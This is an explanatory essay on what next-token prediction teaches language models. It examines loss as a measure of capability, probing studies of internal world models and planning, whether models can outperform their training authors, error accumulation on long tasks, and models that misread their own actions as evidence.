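Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small dataset does not necessarily make the comparison very noisy, because every model is tested on the same text, and a file that is unusually hard for one model will probably be hard for the others. The greater danger is that one company's code is unrepresentative, so a model could improve much more or much less on it than on other material.

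A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96, and a later model that scored 0.91 would be a better predictor than GPT-4. An uncorrected switch could make the curve after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. This effect could not explain the acceleration of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

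Comparisons between companies are harder still. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a way to adjust perplexity for differences in tokenization. After this adjustment, Meta's Llama Scout predicts text substantially worse than models that use far fewer weights for each token. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, avoided the problem by testing Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819, in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman considers the numbers directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. For other companies, he suggests bits per byte, which divides the total loss on a text by its length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. Those companies would also need a different dataset, since few can expect access to OpenAI's private code.

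Even with a shared tokenizer, loss still depends on the training data. OpenAI concedes that code is a poor test of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what it trained them on. The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. If a developer doubles the share of code in the training data, the loss on code will probably fall, even if the model gets no better at history or law. A series that included ordinary prose and scientific writing would help distinguish general improvement from a shift towards programming.

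Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how large any improvement is. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.3, GPT-4 would have had 0.61 of avoidable loss, and the fall to 0.76 would have removed about a quarter of it. If the floor were 0.6, the same fall would have removed almost half. OpenAI expects that progress will appear to slow near the floor, while smaller improvements in perplexity bring larger gains in intelligence. That is plausible, because the easy tokens leave little room for improvement and reducing the remaining loss may require rarer skills. But it also makes the measure hard to test, since both rapid and slow declines in loss could count as evidence of growing intelligence.

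PYMNTS reports a more basic objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove accuracy. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a DeepMind paper from before OpenAI's announcement, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a simple task in which a transformer copies a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies some very long string correctly and with high confidence, there must be another long string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. For example, a string of zeros that ends in a single one is so similar to a string of only zeros that the model's probabilities hardly change, and it gets the last digit wrong. Averaged over thousands of digits, that mistake barely affects the loss. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small transformer and, less cleanly, in Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights.

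Their second argument is that choosing the model with the lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one, if the more accurate one is overconfident. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, gets 80% of them right and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.50. A second model gets 90% right but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Its average loss is 0.69, because each error adds a large loss. In experiments with a model that judged whether strings contained an odd or even number of ones, Veličković and colleagues found that choosing by perplexity led to this mistake mainly when the test data differed from the training data.

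None of this shows that the models in OpenAI's series are ranked wrongly. Pretraining penalises overconfidence, and those models differ in much more than how confident they are. The result is more relevant to the proposal for limits on development, because a model could stay within a limit on average loss and still have a rare but serious failure, or a rare and dangerous skill.

### Does lower loss cause the abilities?

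The mathematics results are OpenAI's most striking evidence. According to Pachocki, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. This comparison rests on a single change of model, and the newer model may also have had better post-training or more time to reason, either of which could have contributed. Mowshowitz similarly asks how much of the correlation is due to everything improving over time.

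A loss figure only summarises a model's predictions, so it cannot cause abilities. A model that had memorised OpenAI's test code would have a loss close to zero on it but would be no better at mathematics. The useful question is whether the weight changes that lower the loss on new text also produce abilities.

Du and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's abilities often follow its prediction error closely. They kept the data sources and the type of network fixed, so newer methods or better text cannot explain why their models improved. The loss predicted performance whether it had fallen because the models were larger or because they were trained for longer. However, they tested only one training recipe. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained language models on simplified text until the loss was close to its minimum. Larger models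 and models trained for longer did better on later tasks than others with the same loss, which indicates that two models can predict equally well but differ in how usable their internal workings are.

A model with lower loss can turn out worse after further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, taken from different points in pretraining and then given the same training to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the extra pretraining had improved the base model. The model was small for the amount of text, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

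OpenAI could test its claim with a similar experiment, by giving base models with losses of, say, 0.82 and 0.76 the same post-training and the same time to reason, then setting them the same unsolved problems. Microsoft's model offers a rougher test, because it reached about the same loss as GPT-5.6 Sol on the same code. If loss largely determines what a developer can get out of a base model, comparable post-training should make the two about equally capable. In October 2026, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft was still post-training MAI-Base-2, apparently the same model, and had reported comparisons only with models whose weights are publicly available.

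## What do predictors learn about the world, and do they plan ahead?

Two models with the same loss may reach their predictions in different ways. One might rely on a huge number of memorised patterns in the wording, while the other keeps track of the things the text is about. Researchers say the second has a world model, an internal representation of the state of some part of the world and how it changes. The loss can't distinguish the two, so researchers look inside the network or test it in situations that were rare in training.

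### Reading a hidden state and changing it

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the weights, activations differ from text to text. To find out whether a model that receives the moves of a board game tracks the board, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to output the position from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activations contain the information in some form. But the network may not use it, and a powerful probe might compute the position itself from a record of the moves. Researchers therefore intervene by altering the activations so that the probe outputs a different position. They then let the network finish its computation and check whether its predictions fit the altered position.

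Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, took both steps with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model never received the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

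The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network. For the intervention, Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the state of one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board. The predictions contained 0.12 mistakes per position on average, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the training data.

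Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the earlier linear probe had failed. The model's activations distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, rather than black from white. "Black" means "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, and no single weighted sum can express a rule that reverses every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so this result is stronger evidence that the model itself had worked out the board. The researchers could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board just by adding one vector to the activations at each layer. Late in the game, however, the model often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than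 the full board, so it probably also uses shortcuts.

### A taxi driver's map

Random Othello games are a favourable case because they cover a wide range of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Each route lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on shortest routes and another on random ones. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and the shortest-route model found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

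Making legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned a map, as the researchers show with an imaginary game. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and they may choose any column that isn't full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test is whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should if its map is accurate. A perfect model would score 1 on this test. The random-route model scored 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10.

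Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. A map drawn from true routes with random errors added at the same rate was much more accurate, so occasional errors could not explain the result. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. When they replaced 10% of turns, only 6% of the shortest-route model's journeys were valid. The random-route model still performed well at that rate, but about half of its journeys failed when 75% of turns were replaced.

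Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-route model's activations and found an almost complete map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there. They also "teleported" the taxi by replacing the vector for its current intersection with the vector for another intersection one turn from the destination. The probability of the correct turn from the new intersection rose from 10% to 57% on average, which shows that the model used its map to predict turns.

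Most of the model's errors came from misrepresenting its current position. The network stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their vectors overlap. Late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection becomes weak. This situation was very rare in training. The vector for a different intersection can then outweigh the correct one, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. Usually the chosen turn is still legal, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the test with two routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69. That score is still far from 1, so the weak signal may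 not be the only problem.

This reply works only for the random-route model. Beckmann and colleagues found that only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route model met the same 90% standard. That model could plan ordinary journeys very well without anything like a full map.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts the movements of planets would discover gravity. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five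 samples of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give two reasons for the failure. One is that the original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that errors would not build up.

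The other reason is how much of the past the model can use. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model that receives only the last two positions therefore needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues found the force encoded almost perfectly in the activations of such a model (R² of about 0.999). A model that received 100 positions encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (about 0.998). It could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton. It also predicted better than the two-position model, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Lower prediction error therefore favoured Kepler's geometry over Newton's mechanics. (The experiment was easier than the original,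 since every simulated sun had the same gravitational pull, which is why two positions were enough.)

The elliptical shape is also a fact about the world, so the 100-position model did learn something real. A predictor learns whatever structure helps it predict, which may not be the structure that scientists consider fundamental or that transfers best to other problems.

### What the training data require

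The variety of situations in the training data could explain both the Othello and taxi results. Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello models. The one trained on random games did well at recognising when different openings led to the same position, and it played almost perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on championship games failed both tests. Expert players reach only a small fraction of the possible positions, just as drivers on shortest routes rarely end up in unusual places. A predictor can do well on such data without distinguishing every state, while random moves constantly create situations where the differences matter.

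Even a model trained on random games may keep only the distinctions it needs. In their later paper, Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello models to output the board and found that the boards they got wrong often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. They conclude that such models develop rules of thumb for one task instead of a world model they can apply to others. Their own data suggest that this is too strong, because learning to predict moves taught a transformer something about the board that helped with a new task. After retraining to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training.

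What large language models learn is harder to determine, because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that web text describes. Most tests therefore examine only the models' answers. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. They also ran a small experiment in which they gave newer models, including OpenAI's o3, a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without explaining what the values were. The models' estimates of the remaining values were mostly poor.

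Spatial tasks remain difficult for the leading systems of 2026. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models that accept images can reconstruct and navigate a scene shown from several viewpoints. GPT-6 Astra had the best results but succeeded in only 30.3% of the navigation tasks. All the models were better at the relative arrangement of objects than at actual distances. Such failures could mean that a model lacks an internal map or that it has one and fails to use it. The taxi model's failures were ambiguous in the same way until Beckmann and colleagues examined its internals.

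### Uncertainty in the activations

Text often leaves the state of the world uncertain, so the best predictor has to track probabilities. Suppose a process is equally likely to be in hidden state A, B or C, and it produces a token that has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.1 in each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities of the three states become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. We can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C, and each new token moves the point. For some processes, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

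In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the output of such a process. They found a two-dimensional projection of the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs, in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal. The urn experiments had shown that a transformer's predictions can match those of a Bayesian predictor, and here the Bayesian probabilities themselves could be read from the network's activations. The projection is a linear probe, so it cannot by itself show that the network uses those probabilities.

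Two belief states may give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for the token after that. A model that encodes the full belief state therefore has some information that helps predict later tokens but not the next one.

### Preparing for later tokens

Training can encourage this, even though each part of the loss concerns a single token, because transformers reuse earlier computations. When the model predicts the five-hundredth token, it can draw on activations it computed at earlier positions, so gradient descent on the loss for that token also adjusts those earlier computations. If working something out at token 100 helps enough at token 500, training can favour it even if it makes the prediction at token 100 slightly worse.

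Researchers can sometimes decode upcoming tokens from a model's activations. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compare two explanations for this in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* Under "pre-caching", the model computes something now because later tokens will need it. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and the result happens to be useful later. To distinguish the two, they trained models "myopically", so that the loss on later tokens could not shape earlier computations. This should make a model much worse if it depends on pre-caching. They found little pre-caching in small models like GPT-2, but it became more important in larger models.

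Later experiments suggest that whether models plan ahead depends on the text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Google's Gemma 2 on ordinary text. The features that training had shaped most to help at later positions contributed less to predicting tokens a few places ahead than features that served the current prediction. This supports the breadcrumbs account. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on artificial tasks. On text that followed a simple grammar, the models' computations before each output mostly concerned the next few tokens, but on path-finding problems they contained much information about distant steps. Most ordinary sentences require little foresight, so an average over them may miss planning in the few that need it.

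### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A rhyming couplet is one of those places, because the words of the second line have to lead up to a rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes such lines. The researchers used a tool that breaks the model's activations down into millions of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea. Features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the first line ended in "night", for example, these might be features for "light" and "sight". When the researchers suppressed the features for the planned word and activated those for another, the ending of the line changed accordingly. The same intervention at other positions had no effect, so the model seems to have selected the rhyme at the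 line break.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that the model and the tool are both proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the whole experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so the result cannot show that prediction alone taught it to plan.

Researchers have since looked for the same behaviour in models with public weights, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adding a suitable vector to the activations changes the rhyme in many models. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. With a linear probe, they could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when they copied activations from one run of a model into another, they found that only the 27-billion-weight Gemma-3 depended on this information.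 The results may differ because adding a strong enough vector could change the rhyme even in a model that normally determines the rhyme later.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter definition, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". Some models met this standard. They had features for "accountant" that caused them to write "an", and suppressing those features changed the output. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

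Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether changing a planned rhyme also changes the words before it. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, the altered line diverged from the original no earlier than it would have from random sampling alone. In models with 8 and 14 billion weights, it diverged earlier, so the larger models do adjust the words leading up to the rhyme. All these plans are unwritten and cover at most a line or so of verse, so they are weak evidence about a model's ability to plan a long project.

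### What the plans are for

The taxi model shows most clearly what this kind of planning involves, because its training is fully known. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model's activations encode the direction of the destination, and they call this encoding a goal compass. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The taxi went north when they fixed the compass on north.

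Although this looks like the pursuit of a goal, the destination is only a token at the start of the text, and the model does not head for it as directly as it could. The routes in its training data were indirect, so its own routes are too, and it often overshoots the destination and loops back. Beckmann and colleagues could make the model drive almost as if it had learned from shortest routes by adjusting a single direction in its activations. The model can therefore arrive sooner, but it normally drives only as directly as is typical of the routes it learned to predict. A system with a preference for arriving would have no reason to drive less directly than it could.

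A planned rhyme can be understood in a similar way to in-context learning, which the Bayesian account describes as an average over concepts. The probability of the next word in a poem is an average over the possible rhymes, weighted by how likely each rhyme is, not by how good it would be. A model that settles on a likely rhyme and then chooses words that lead up to it is approximating this average. If the poem's opening suggested a poet who rhymes badly, an accurate predictor would plan a bad rhyme.

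World models and plans are therefore not enough to show agency in the fuller sense, which requires preferences about future states. A theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must have world models, but it doesn't follow that every system with a world model is an agent. These experiments also don't show that a predictor lacks preferences, since a system that had them could use the same maps and plans. If a model is continuing an email from a salesperson who wants to win a contract, it can plan steps towards winning it just as it plans a rhyme, because those steps are the likely next sentences.

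## What are the limits of learning from prediction alone?

A model that accurately predicts a bad poet's next line would produce a bad line, so one might expect a model trained on human text to be no better at anything than the people who wrote it. Critics have also argued that small errors add up over long tasks, that next-token training fails to teach some kinds of planning, and that a model that has only read about other people's actions will misunderstand its own. Researchers found several of these problems in small or old models. The leading systems of 2026 have overcome some of them, though usually not through pretraining alone.

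### Can a model be better than its authors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can require more than human intelligence. His examples include the text mentioned earlier that gives a product before its prime factors, and the results section of a scientific paper, which reports findings that the scientists themselves may have been unable to predict. Even human errors are hard to predict, because predicting which mistake someone will make takes more insight than making it. A model that can play an error-prone character is therefore not necessarily error-prone itself.

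However, training may not take a model that far. Suppose the products in the factoring example have 600 digits and each digit is a token. A model that cannot factor them will have a loss of about 2.3 on most digits of the first prime, the same as random guessing. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and no small change to the weights will enable such a model to partly factor 600-digit numbers. Its loss on those digits will probably stay at about 2.3 however long training lasts. The hardest parts of the task are therefore a poor guide to what a trained model can do. A model is more likely to surpass the people who wrote its training text where they missed a pattern that it can learn gradually.

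A model can also outperform its authors without solving anything they could not. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show how with an argument about averages. Suppose that a chess position has seven plausible moves, and that each author plays the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A perfect predictor assigns the moves exactly these probabilities. If a program samples from them, it plays the best move 40% of the time, just as the authors do. More generally, if k authors contribute equally to the data, the perfect predictor's probabilities are the average of theirs:

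P(move | position) = (1/k) × Σ Pᵢ(move | position)

The program's expected score is then the average of the authors' scores, which cannot be higher than the best author's. But a program that always takes the most likely move will play the best move every time.

Developers can also choose something in between by setting a temperature, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 40% to 73%, and at 0.25 it rises to 98%.

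A program that always picks the most likely move is in effect taking a vote among the players it learned from, and this works even when they have different strengths. If three players each play a different phase of the game perfectly and choose at random among ten moves in the other two, the average probability of the best move in every phase is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or 40%, and no other move gets more than 7%. The program therefore plays the best move throughout the game, although each player is reliable in only one phase. The vote fails when players share a mistake. If 60% of them choose the same bad move, the program will play it every time.

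Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on players rated up to a certain limit. At a temperature close to zero, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed it. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, which cancel out, whereas the mistakes of players rated 1500 are less varied and do not. They did find less variety of moves in the stronger players' games. Since none of the models got far beyond 1500, the small size of the networks may also have limited them.

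Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the low temperature prevented a blunder. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish error removal from two other ways a model can outperform the people who produced its training data, which they call skill selection and skill generalization. In their experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped models outperform any single expert.

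The mathematics results published by OpenAI include solutions to problems that nobody had solved before, so finished systems are not strictly limited to what humans have already done. However, these results do not show how far prediction alone can go, because the systems that produced them had also been through post-training.

### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among those who argue that a system which generates one token at a time will inevitably go wrong on long tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the argument as a formula. If a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, then

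P(no mistake in n steps) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 200 steps 13% of the time.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the model makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks perfectly.

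The argument also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it noticed and fixed 95% of them, its effective error rate would fall to 0.05% per step, and it would complete 100 steps without an uncorrected error 95% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan similarly argue that the formula describes a failure to carry out a plan, and that a program that checks the output and backtracks when it finds an error might still get the right plan out of the same model. Most tasks also have more than one acceptable answer, so an unexpected token is often not a mistake.

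Long runs by agents in 2026 show that the assumptions cannot all hold. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, current language models can carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. These tasks can easily take thousands of tokens. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, a 2,000-token run would succeed about once in 500 million attempts. Agents can also use the error messages and test results they receive as they work to try to repair their mistakes. But the article also says that the leading models are often unreliable on tasks with many steps, so accumulating errors are still a problem even when the error rate is lower.

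Planning puzzles give clearer evidence because a program can check every step. In Blocksworld, a model must rearrange towers of labelled blocks by moving one block at a time. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Corrêa and colleagues in which leading models produced valid plans of up to 1,194 steps. If each step had a 99% chance of being correct, a plan that long would be valid about once in 160,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, a model would have to leave an uncorrected mistake in fewer than one step in 1,700.

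Errors still limit the size and depth of the problems these models can solve reliably. Bohnet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It solved some very large problems but failed intermittently on others. On an abstract version of the puzzle, failures began at around 90 target blocks, and beyond 150 the model failed consistently. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports a similar decline in somewhat older systems, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Their accuracy fell quickly as the problems got deeper, even when the task was to follow a chain with only one possible next step. The models also seemed to write less reasoning as the problems got harder, so a limit on answer length cannot explain the decline.

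### A planning problem that training hides

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the argument about accumulating errors misses a deeper problem, which is that next-token training may fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place. They demonstrate this with a simple puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point, and the model must give the path that ends at a particular goal. For example, suppose the paths from point 7 are

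7 → 3 → 9 → 4

7 → 12 → 5 → 20

The model receives the links in random order, along with the start, 7, and the goal, 20. The correct answer is 7, 12, 5, 20. An easy way to find it is to work backwards from 20, since only 5 links to 20 and only 12 links to 5.

Next-token training makes this method hard to discover. When the model predicts the token after 12, its input already contains the correct 12, so it only has to find the link that starts with 12 and copy the other end. It can predict the token after 20 the same way. Gradient descent soon finds this shortcut, and the loss on the later tokens falls close to zero, so those tokens barely change the weights.

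Only the first choice, between 3 and 12, still requires the model to look ahead, so it has to learn the whole method from a single token. A method that traces the path back correctly for two steps but fails on the third does no better than guessing, so training can't build on partial success. If the model had ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would be right.

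Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintentional cues. They trained transformers and another type of network, Mamba, on up to 200,000 of these puzzles. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs with five paths they chose the right path only about 20% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

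The researchers also showed that the networks could solve the puzzle. When the training answers listed the path from the goal back to the start, even small models learned the task easily, because each step was now a simple lookup. Another remedy, teacherless training, hid the earlier tokens of the answer so that the models could not use the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data.

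Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing could happen with more natural text. An author may decide on a character's backstory before writing the conflict that comes first in the book. A model that predicts the ending from the pages before it might never learn to plan in that order. They acknowledge that this is hard to test. The rhyme experiments are some evidence against a general version of the claim, since some models settle on a rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it. But those experiments only show this over a line or so.

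Later experiments suggest that the problem is less absolute than it first appeared, but that larger models do not escape it. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models to give only the first step of the path, without any written reasoning. A transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B, which are thousands of times larger, managed five after further training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and examples in the prompt, reached seven. (These figures count any performance reliably above chance, so they are generous.)

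Xu and colleagues found that models trained on five-step puzzles could often solve puzzles with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. The networks were therefore capable of solving the longer puzzles, but the training signal was too weak for them to discover the method. In earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

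Written reasoning largely removes the obstacle, because the first token of the answer is no longer difficult once a model has written the path backwards. Xu and colleagues trained models to do this, and after only 20 weight updates the models solved puzzles that required 20 steps, the most tested. Bohnet and colleagues point out that Blocksworld has essentially the same structure as the path puzzle, with the table as the starting point and each tower as a path. Gemini 3 Pro solved versions with more than 100 towers, including some that described the blocks only as an abstract graph. A leading model of 2026 can therefore solve large versions of this problem when it can reason in writing, but otherwise it can look only a few steps ahead.

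Other researchers have changed what the model predicts during training:

- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds the task of ranking tokens by how soon they will appear. On graphs with five paths of length five, this gave perfect results, while models trained to predict several tokens at once failed.
- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state, and reports success rates close to 100% on all the path puzzles it tried. It also finds that some rival methods make ordinary next-token prediction worse.
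- Diffusion language models fill in missing tokens in any order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) finds that they can solve the path puzzle almost perfectly, but that some training runs fail to discover the backwards method and end up guessing.
- Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, let a model compute several steps ahead internally before it commits to a token, which improved its performance on mazes and Sudoku.

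None of these methods needs a reward. The data still supply the correct answers, so the puzzle shows a weakness of predicting one token at a time rather than a limit on learning from prediction in general.

### When a model mistakes its actions for evidence

When a predictor starts to act, it faces a different problem because its own outputs become part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

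Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half of containing the prize, picks box 1 at random and adds "opens box 1" to its input. In the training data, a prize always followed those words, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The right probability is still one half, because choosing a box at random provides no evidence about what is in it.

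The model's mistake is to treat its own action as though the expert had chosen it. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards, the model updates its beliefs as follows:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle term measures how likely the expert would be to choose this action. It is useful evidence when the expert acts, but the model should leave it out when the model itself chose the action. Statisticians call such an action an intervention.

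The error can persist even when observations contradict it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the model's probability that arm 3 is best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%, so it becomes more likely to pull arm 3 again. In two of the three sample runs they show, a model with this flaw kept returning to a bad arm. Models that treated their actions as interventions mostly settled on the best one.

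A chatbot might guess what is on a restaurant's menu and then treat its own guess as information about the menu. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined dialogue, which does not show how often real models do it. They expect the effect to be small when the model receives plenty of outside information. If they are right, current agents that read files and run tests should usually be at little risk, and the risk should be greater when a model writes at length about something it cannot check.

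They also describe a way to remove the problem through training. The model chooses its own actions, and at each step an expert shows what they would have done. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's choices. A fixed set of demonstrations is not enough in general, because it may not reveal what the expert knew.

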